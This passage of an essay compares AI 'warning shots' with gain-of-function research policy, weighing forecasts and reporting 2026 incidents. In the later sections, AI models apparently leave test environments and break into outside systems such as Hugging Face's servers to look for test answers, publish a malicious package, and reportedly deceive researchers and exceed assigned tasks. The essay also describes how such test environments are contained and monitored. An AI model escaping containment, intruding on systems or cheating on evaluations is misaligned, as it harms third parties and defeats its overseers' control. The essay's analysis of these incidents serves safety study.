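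The critics had a point about timing. The US funding ban came about six and a half years after the pandemic began, within the range they had described.

### A small chance of a laboratory origin

In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after his book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord was puzzled by how little people seemed to care where COVID-19 came from. He noted that the actions of one laboratory may have killed more than 25 million people, and he would have expected the trial of the century. Yet gain-of-function research was carrying on "more or less as it did before". Biosecurity experts had expected governments to panic, spend heavily and then lose interest, but in Ord's view Britain and the United States never even panicked.

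He described credible investigations as about evenly split on the origin, which gives the lab-origin hypothesis more weight than most scientists in the 2024 survey did. But the pessimists' argument doesn't depend on even odds. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for halting the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, takes no position on where the virus came from, but argues that even a "remote chance" that risky research had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest work.

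The reasoning is about expected losses. By Ord's figure, a 1% chance that research caused the pandemic is equivalent to 250,000 deaths. Soares and Yudkowsky think little would be lost by stopping the research, because it has produced almost no benefit and few scientists do it.

The argument has two weak points. A ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented an accident with a natural one, so the relevant probability is lower than the probability of a lab origin. Soares and Yudkowsky also claim that biologists tend to recommend against the research, but hundreds of scientists signed statements on each side in 2014. Even if enhanced viruses accounted for only a tenth of that 1%, though, the expected toll would still be 25,000 deaths, and defenders of the research would have to show benefits on that scale.

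Fabian Schimpf, another participant in the 2022 discussion, offered a simpler explanation for governments' inaction, which was that officials believed the virus had come from animals and so saw no warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects against natural viruses too. Schimpf still found his explanation encouraging, because it would mean that governments can act on a problem once they recognise it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected people to explain away an AI accident as well, perhaps by blaming one company's wicked chief executive.

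### Tracing a failure to its cause

Soares and Yudkowsky have another reason to doubt that warnings about AI will help. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers concluded that it probably started near a leaky coolant line, where a moving door had rubbed the insulation off a wire. They also found that the fire was so deadly because the cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because the crew could not open the hatch until they had vented the cabin, using controls behind the fire. NASA built a new spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

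AI companies, by contrast, respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of users suffering psychosis or killing themselves. Developers train a model on data and do not design its inner workings part by part, so Soares and Yudkowsky think nobody can find the equivalent of the worn wire. A company may know which round of training made a behaviour more common without knowing what inside the model produces it, so retraining is at best a narrow fix.

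The contrast matters more for whether engineers can make a technology safe than for whether the authorities will restrict it. In these biosafety cases, a clear explanation of what went wrong was neither enough to stop the research nor needed for a ban. The CDC reconstructed its 2014 accidents about as well as NASA reconstructed the fire, down to the number of minutes a scientist had spent in the laboratory. It then continued the same kinds of research and had another accident within months. The US government, however, banned funding for dangerous gain-of-function research without knowing how the pandemic had begun.

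### What a warning shot needs

In 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development set out the conditions for a successful warning shot. It has to be likely to happen while there is still time to respond. It should be shocking, sudden and outside what people thought plausible. People must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly. It must also turn them against further AI development, because many disasters could just as easily increase demand for AI. It helps if a workable policy is ready and has well-placed advocates.

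A pandemic that AI had helped to cause would be shocking, but these researchers thought it probably wouldn't lead people to blame AI or turn against it. Investigators have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that a virus existed only because of help from AI. Even if they could show this, governments would probably want more AI to develop treatments and prepare for the next outbreak.

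COVID-19 met these two conditions better than the framework might suggest. Nobody has proved that the virus came from a laboratory, but the administration that banned the funding had already declared that it did, and that belief was enough for it to act. The research also faced a backlash, although mostly in one political party.

The biosafety record best supports the condition about having a policy ready. Critics of the ferret studies had argued their case for almost three years before the 2014 accidents drew attention to it. The 2026 ban drew on a list of experiments that the government had published in 2012. Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. US officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence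 in the same way. It might also lead to badly targeted rules, and the suspension of tuberculosis projects in 2025 suggests that this happens in biology too.

A near-miss can also reassure people. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of the Cold War, when commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times. Because no nuclear war followed, some people conclude that the danger was never serious. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Governments find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen, so a concrete incident may make it possible to discuss pauses and compulsory oversight. The 2014 funding pause fits this account well, since the government acted within four months of that summer's accidents even though nobody fell ill, but it is weaker evidence that such action will last.

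### Putting numbers on it

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares had considered the wrong audience. Hubinger's main hope was that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worried about the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and to make companies more willing to use the results. If they are right, a government's failure to ban an experiment is weak evidence of what a warning shot would achieve. The CDC is a closer parallel because it ran the laboratories itself. It shut two of them and halted shipments without waiting for a new law but, unlike an AI company, it had no competitors ready to take over the work.

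The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate the value of warning shots in the same discussion. He assumed that AI would end in disaster without any, and asked how likely they were to change that outcome. He split the question into four steps and gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier steps had gone well:

1. at least one warning shot happens (75%);
2. people concerned about AI risk have a good plan for responding (50%);
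3. they have enough influence to get the plan carried out (35%);
4. the plan makes the difference between disaster and a flourishing future (5%).

The product 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 is about 0.66%. Lifland thought this was quite high for a single influence on such a difficult problem.

The biosafety record bears mainly on the third step, the probability that the plan would be carried out. If a reader agrees with Soares and cuts it from 35% to 10%, the result falls to about 0.19%. A reader who considers the 2026 ban a great success and raises it to 70% gets 1.3%. Even 100% gives only 1.9%, because the probability of the last step is so low. That probability depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which we can't determine from the history of laboratory accidents.

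Thomas Larsen, also an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic about getting a warning shot but much more optimistic about its effects. He put the chance of one below 10%. If it came, he thought there was about an 80% chance that society would put more resources into alignment and become more cautious about making AI more capable, and about a 70% chance that this response would be enough. Together, these estimates put the chance of a warning shot followed by a sufficient response at just under 6%. If a warning shot did happen, Larsen's estimates imply a 56% chance of a sufficient response, compared with less than 1% for Lifland's.

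The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because only Lifland assumed that the outcome would otherwise be disastrous. But much of the gap comes from whom they expected to respond. Larsen largely agreed with Soares about governments and was counting on AI researchers, who he thought would be easier to persuade. He supposed that OpenAI had about 100 people making AI more capable and 30 working on alignment, and that it would move most of its resources to alignment after a warning shot. Habryka did not believe that 30 people there worked on alignment, and offered to bet against the 80%. The biosafety record only partly supports Larsen's view. Scientists began the campaign that led to the 2014 pause, but others in the same field opposed it.

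### Was the research "largely unfettered"?

In August 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote that gain-of-function research around the world "continues largely unfettered". This was already doubtful for research funded by the US government, because Trump had ordered the suspension of dangerous projects three months earlier. *Will there be warning shots?* concedes in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for such work, but says there had been little or no global coordination.

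The July 2026 policy, which Bhattacharya describes as the first explicit prohibition, refutes the broader claim that a government would not ban the riskiest research even after a pandemic. In 2022, one reader asked Soares's side whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would change their view of warning shots. The restrictions took longer than that, but they are still the kind of evidence the reader was asking about, and they count against the pessimistic case.

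Much of that case still holds. The ban took more than six years, and its enforcement system was still incomplete in early December 2026. That pace may be normal for a difficult reform, but a response that slow would do little against a danger that grows much faster. The 2024 election also played a part, so it is hard to credit the policy to the warning alone.

The gap for privately funded work also remains. Trump's order of May 2025 gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy for governing and tracking this research, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker*. That period ended in early November 2025. The policy issued the following July promises only that a working group "will explore" further measures.

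The policy is similarly limited abroad. It forbids federal funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards if they want US money. The U.S. Government only "encourages" a worldwide halt to research that other governments or companies fund. The ban would not apply if Chinese scientists used Chinese money to resume the kind of coronavirus work at issue in Wuhan.

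These gaps matter for the comparison with AI because the US government acted where it was funding the research and could stop, whereas most frontier AI development is private. The closest equivalent to that development is the biological research that the policy does not cover. Soares's observation that laboratories often depend on public money has held up better than his prediction that governments would not use the power this gives them.

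Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, draws a more hopeful lesson in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He argues that the gain-of-function ban shows President Trump is willing to step in when scientists misjudge costs and benefits, and that Trump should do the same with AI. Borelli mistakenly calls the July 2026 measure an executive order. According to the U.S. Government, it is a policy that the White House science office issued in response to the executive order of May 2025. The error doesn't undermine his point about Trump's willingness to act, but it obscures how much the ban relies on conditions attached to federal funding.

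Borelli proposes a less extreme approach to AI, with compulsory reporting of incidents, government oversight of systems that companies use only internally, and eventually a way to limit the pace of development. Compulsory reporting would at least give officials the kind of evidence that the CDC's leaders didn't have for 47 days in 2014. He also thinks limits on American companies would be futile unless China accepted them too. No such agreement yet exists for gain-of-function research, which receives far less funding.

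## How far AI incidents resemble laboratory accidents

Until the summer of 2026, anyone who compared AI with pathogen research had to guess how AI companies would behave after a containment failure. In July, OpenAI had one, and Anthropic then discovered several of its own. Both companies published enough detail for us to ask the same questions about them as about the CDC in 2014: what stopped, who investigated, which rule changed, and whether the change lasted.

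### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a research model it never meant to release. It had weakened the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The models left their test environment and, over the weekend of 11 July, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

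Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose AI was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Staff connected the alarm to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in occurred, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

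OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it into a public dataset. They had also used four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

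The first signs came much earlier, in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent, a model working through a task by itself, reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Their fix was narrow, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

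About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the day OpenAI understood what had happened, slightly longer than the 47-day silence over the CDC's influenza sample. In both cases, someone inside knew part of the explanation, and an outside organisation suffered the consequences first. The poultry laboratory whose chickens died knew who had sent the sample, whereas Hugging Face did not know whom to contact.

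### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

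Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. This resembles the anthrax accident more closely than OpenAI's case does, because CDC staff moved samples they wrongly believed were dead, and Anthropic staff ran tests in an environment they wrongly believed was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking the internet connections before testing could have caught the mistake.

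The search also missed a case. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, which had happened in January and which nobody had noticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By then, Meta had also disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during safety testing (Nolan, 2026).

### What the companies halted

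OpenAI took the research model out of use and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming under new controls. OpenAI attributed these measures partly to the intrusion and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

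The pause did not stop releases for long. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and two more GPT-6 models followed within weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave these results as its reason, not the July intrusion. The decision may still be connected to the intrusion, since OpenAI had responded to it in August by promising stricter alignment requirements.

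Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review, and later paused its riskier training for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to seal the test environment, check the seal before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works.

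Some of the measures in the same document came before the incidents, so they weren't a response to them. In April Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive that moved about 150 engineers off product work. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. Anthropic concedes that the security work failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The CDC had made the same kind of mistake when it wrote a safeguard for anthrax DNA that did not cover proteins.

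### Who investigated

Each company led the inquiry into its own failure. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report. Anthropic worked first with Irregular, which had a stake in the result, and planned an independent review by METR. The AI companies invited their investigators, whereas in 2014 the CDC handed the anthrax investigation to another government department. Congress could have opened its own inquiry, but at first there was only an oversight letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat.

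Outsiders had access to the companies' unreleased models before the July incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them, then decided which of that information METR could publish. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI placed outside assessors, including METR, inside the company on a more lasting basis, and both kept a right to redact. These assessors can see far more of the companies' work than the NSABB could see of a virology laboratory's, but they have no power to stop that work.

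### Binding rules and voluntary promises

When OpenAI's models left their test environment, California already required the largest developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, under a rule in effect since January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the intrusion under that law. The CDC's influenza team relied on a similar gap in 2014. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, though The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about the incident.

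Most of what followed was voluntary. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the letter to alarm over the intrusion, but the signatories were mainly worried about AI that designs its own successors, which Anthropic had already warned about in June.

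The scientists who met in Cambridge in 2014 had not asked for a moratorium either, but the White House then paused funding. It did less in 2026. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord's wording fits the summer's incidents, and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the incidents had increased scrutiny of the administration. But Trump was also facing midterm elections and local opposition to data centres.

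The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. By 31 December, six companies are supposed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

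The companies interrupted training that they wanted to do, which is more than a narrow fix. The result is less clearly a change of course, because the companies chose when to stop and restart, and the accord leaves that choice with them. NIH once had a similar choice over which proposals to send for further review.

### Money and competition

The government does not fund OpenAI's or Anthropic's training runs, so it can't stop them by withholding grants. The pessimists are right that this makes AI the harder case, but the government can act in other ways. In June 2026, before the intrusion, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, for about two weeks.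 The controls were binding on a private company, which is more than the gain-of-function ban can impose on a privately funded laboratory. But an executive order earlier that month had ruled out using its voluntary testing scheme as the basis for compulsory licensing, so the government can stop a model but has no settled rule for when it will.

The size of the AI industry also supports the pessimists' view. The industry has plenty of money to spend on politics, unlike the few virologists who do the disputed experiments. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave the committee $25 million. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

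However, a large industry also attracts more attention than a specialists' dispute about viruses. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Some of the people with the most to lose from a slowdown have also signed a letter to ask for the means to impose one, though signing has little effect on them until somebody builds those means.

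### Containment and the AI Safety Levels

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The AI levels required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous, and the company promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. That promise gave the levels much of their force. But KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain red lines. Anthropic's new practices for outside testers apply whenever a partner runs hacking tests on a model with weakened safeguards, and don't rely on a scale of levels.

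The July incidents also reversed the usual order of biosafety. A laboratory applies its strictest containment to the live pathogen on the bench, before anything is released. OpenAI and Anthropic put stronger safeguards on their released products than on the models they were still testing. They did this because safeguards would have hidden what the models could do, but it meant that containment depended almost entirely on the test environment. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

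Software is harder to contain than a virus in some ways and easier in others. A model can attack a distant company over a weekend without infecting a worker or travelling in a parcel. But its developer can switch it off, as OpenAI did when it deactivated and encrypted the research model. Nobody can do that to a virus spreading among people. This advantage lasts only while the model stays on its developer's computers. Anthropic reported that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere.

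AI developers can also test containment by having a model try to escape, whereas no one would test a level 4 laboratory by trying to let Ebola out. Anthropic now wants testers to have each model try to break out of its environment before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access.

### Records and causes

The difference that most favours AI is that its incidents can be easier to trace. Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, but Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, and OpenAI could date its models' steps to the day. A government that wants to respond to an AI incident may therefore not have to spend years arguing about whether it happened.

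But the records helped only after somebody looked at them. Anthropic had transcripts of its January incident for months without knowing what was in them. Private companies also controlled the records. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not name the attacker, and OpenAI provided the answer. If a company kept quiet, outsiders could be almost as badly placed as the investigators who asked China for the Wuhan laboratory's records. KQED similarly points out that developers that had disclosed nothing by late July may still have had incidents.

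Records of what a model did also don't fully explain why it did it, whereas the CDC could explain why its procedure might leave anthrax alive. OpenAI blames its models' behavior on several habits they picked up in training, including cheating on tasks and refusing to give up on impossible ones. Anthropic tested a similar idea by training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

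This evidence about causes is better than Soares and Yudkowsky's contrast with the Apollo fire would suggest. It points to a kind of training that can produce the behaviour, and developers can remove some of that training. It doesn't show what changes inside the model, and Anthropic says cheating in training was not the sole cause of its incidents. The newest of the three models in its July report stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Overall, poor understanding of models makes any fix less reliable. In this respect, AI models differ more from anthrax than from an enhanced virus, whose behaviour in people nobody can safely test.

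### A virologist turns the comparison round

Angela Rasmussen, the virologist who had questioned how deadly the ferret-adapted H5N1 was, thinks AI companies get away with things virologists never could. In her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), published on 20 October, she retells the year's AI news as a series of leaks from virology laboratories. "Lab 1" and "Lab 2", recognisably OpenAI and Anthropic, let new viruses infect their competitors and then boast about how dangerous the viruses are. An imaginary member of the public calls for an investigation, then for stricter regulation, and finally asks whether Congress is still there.

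She argues that virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies largely regulate themselves. She is mostly right about the law. A US laboratory must register before it handles anthrax, but OpenAI needed no comparable permission to test a model that could break into other companies' systems.

The satire is less fair about consequences. A virus that infects a new host can keep spreading, whereas Hugging Face shut the intruder out. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both halted work and tightened their controls by the time Rasmussen wrote, but the laboratories in her satire do nothing to improve safety.

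She also defends her own field too strongly. Virologists, she writes, "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", but scientists dispute whether the government-funded ferret studies took such a risk. Regulation also did not stop the CDC's influenza team from keeping its accident quiet for weeks. OpenAI had no duty to report under California's law but went public two days after its alarm. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and called in law enforcement.
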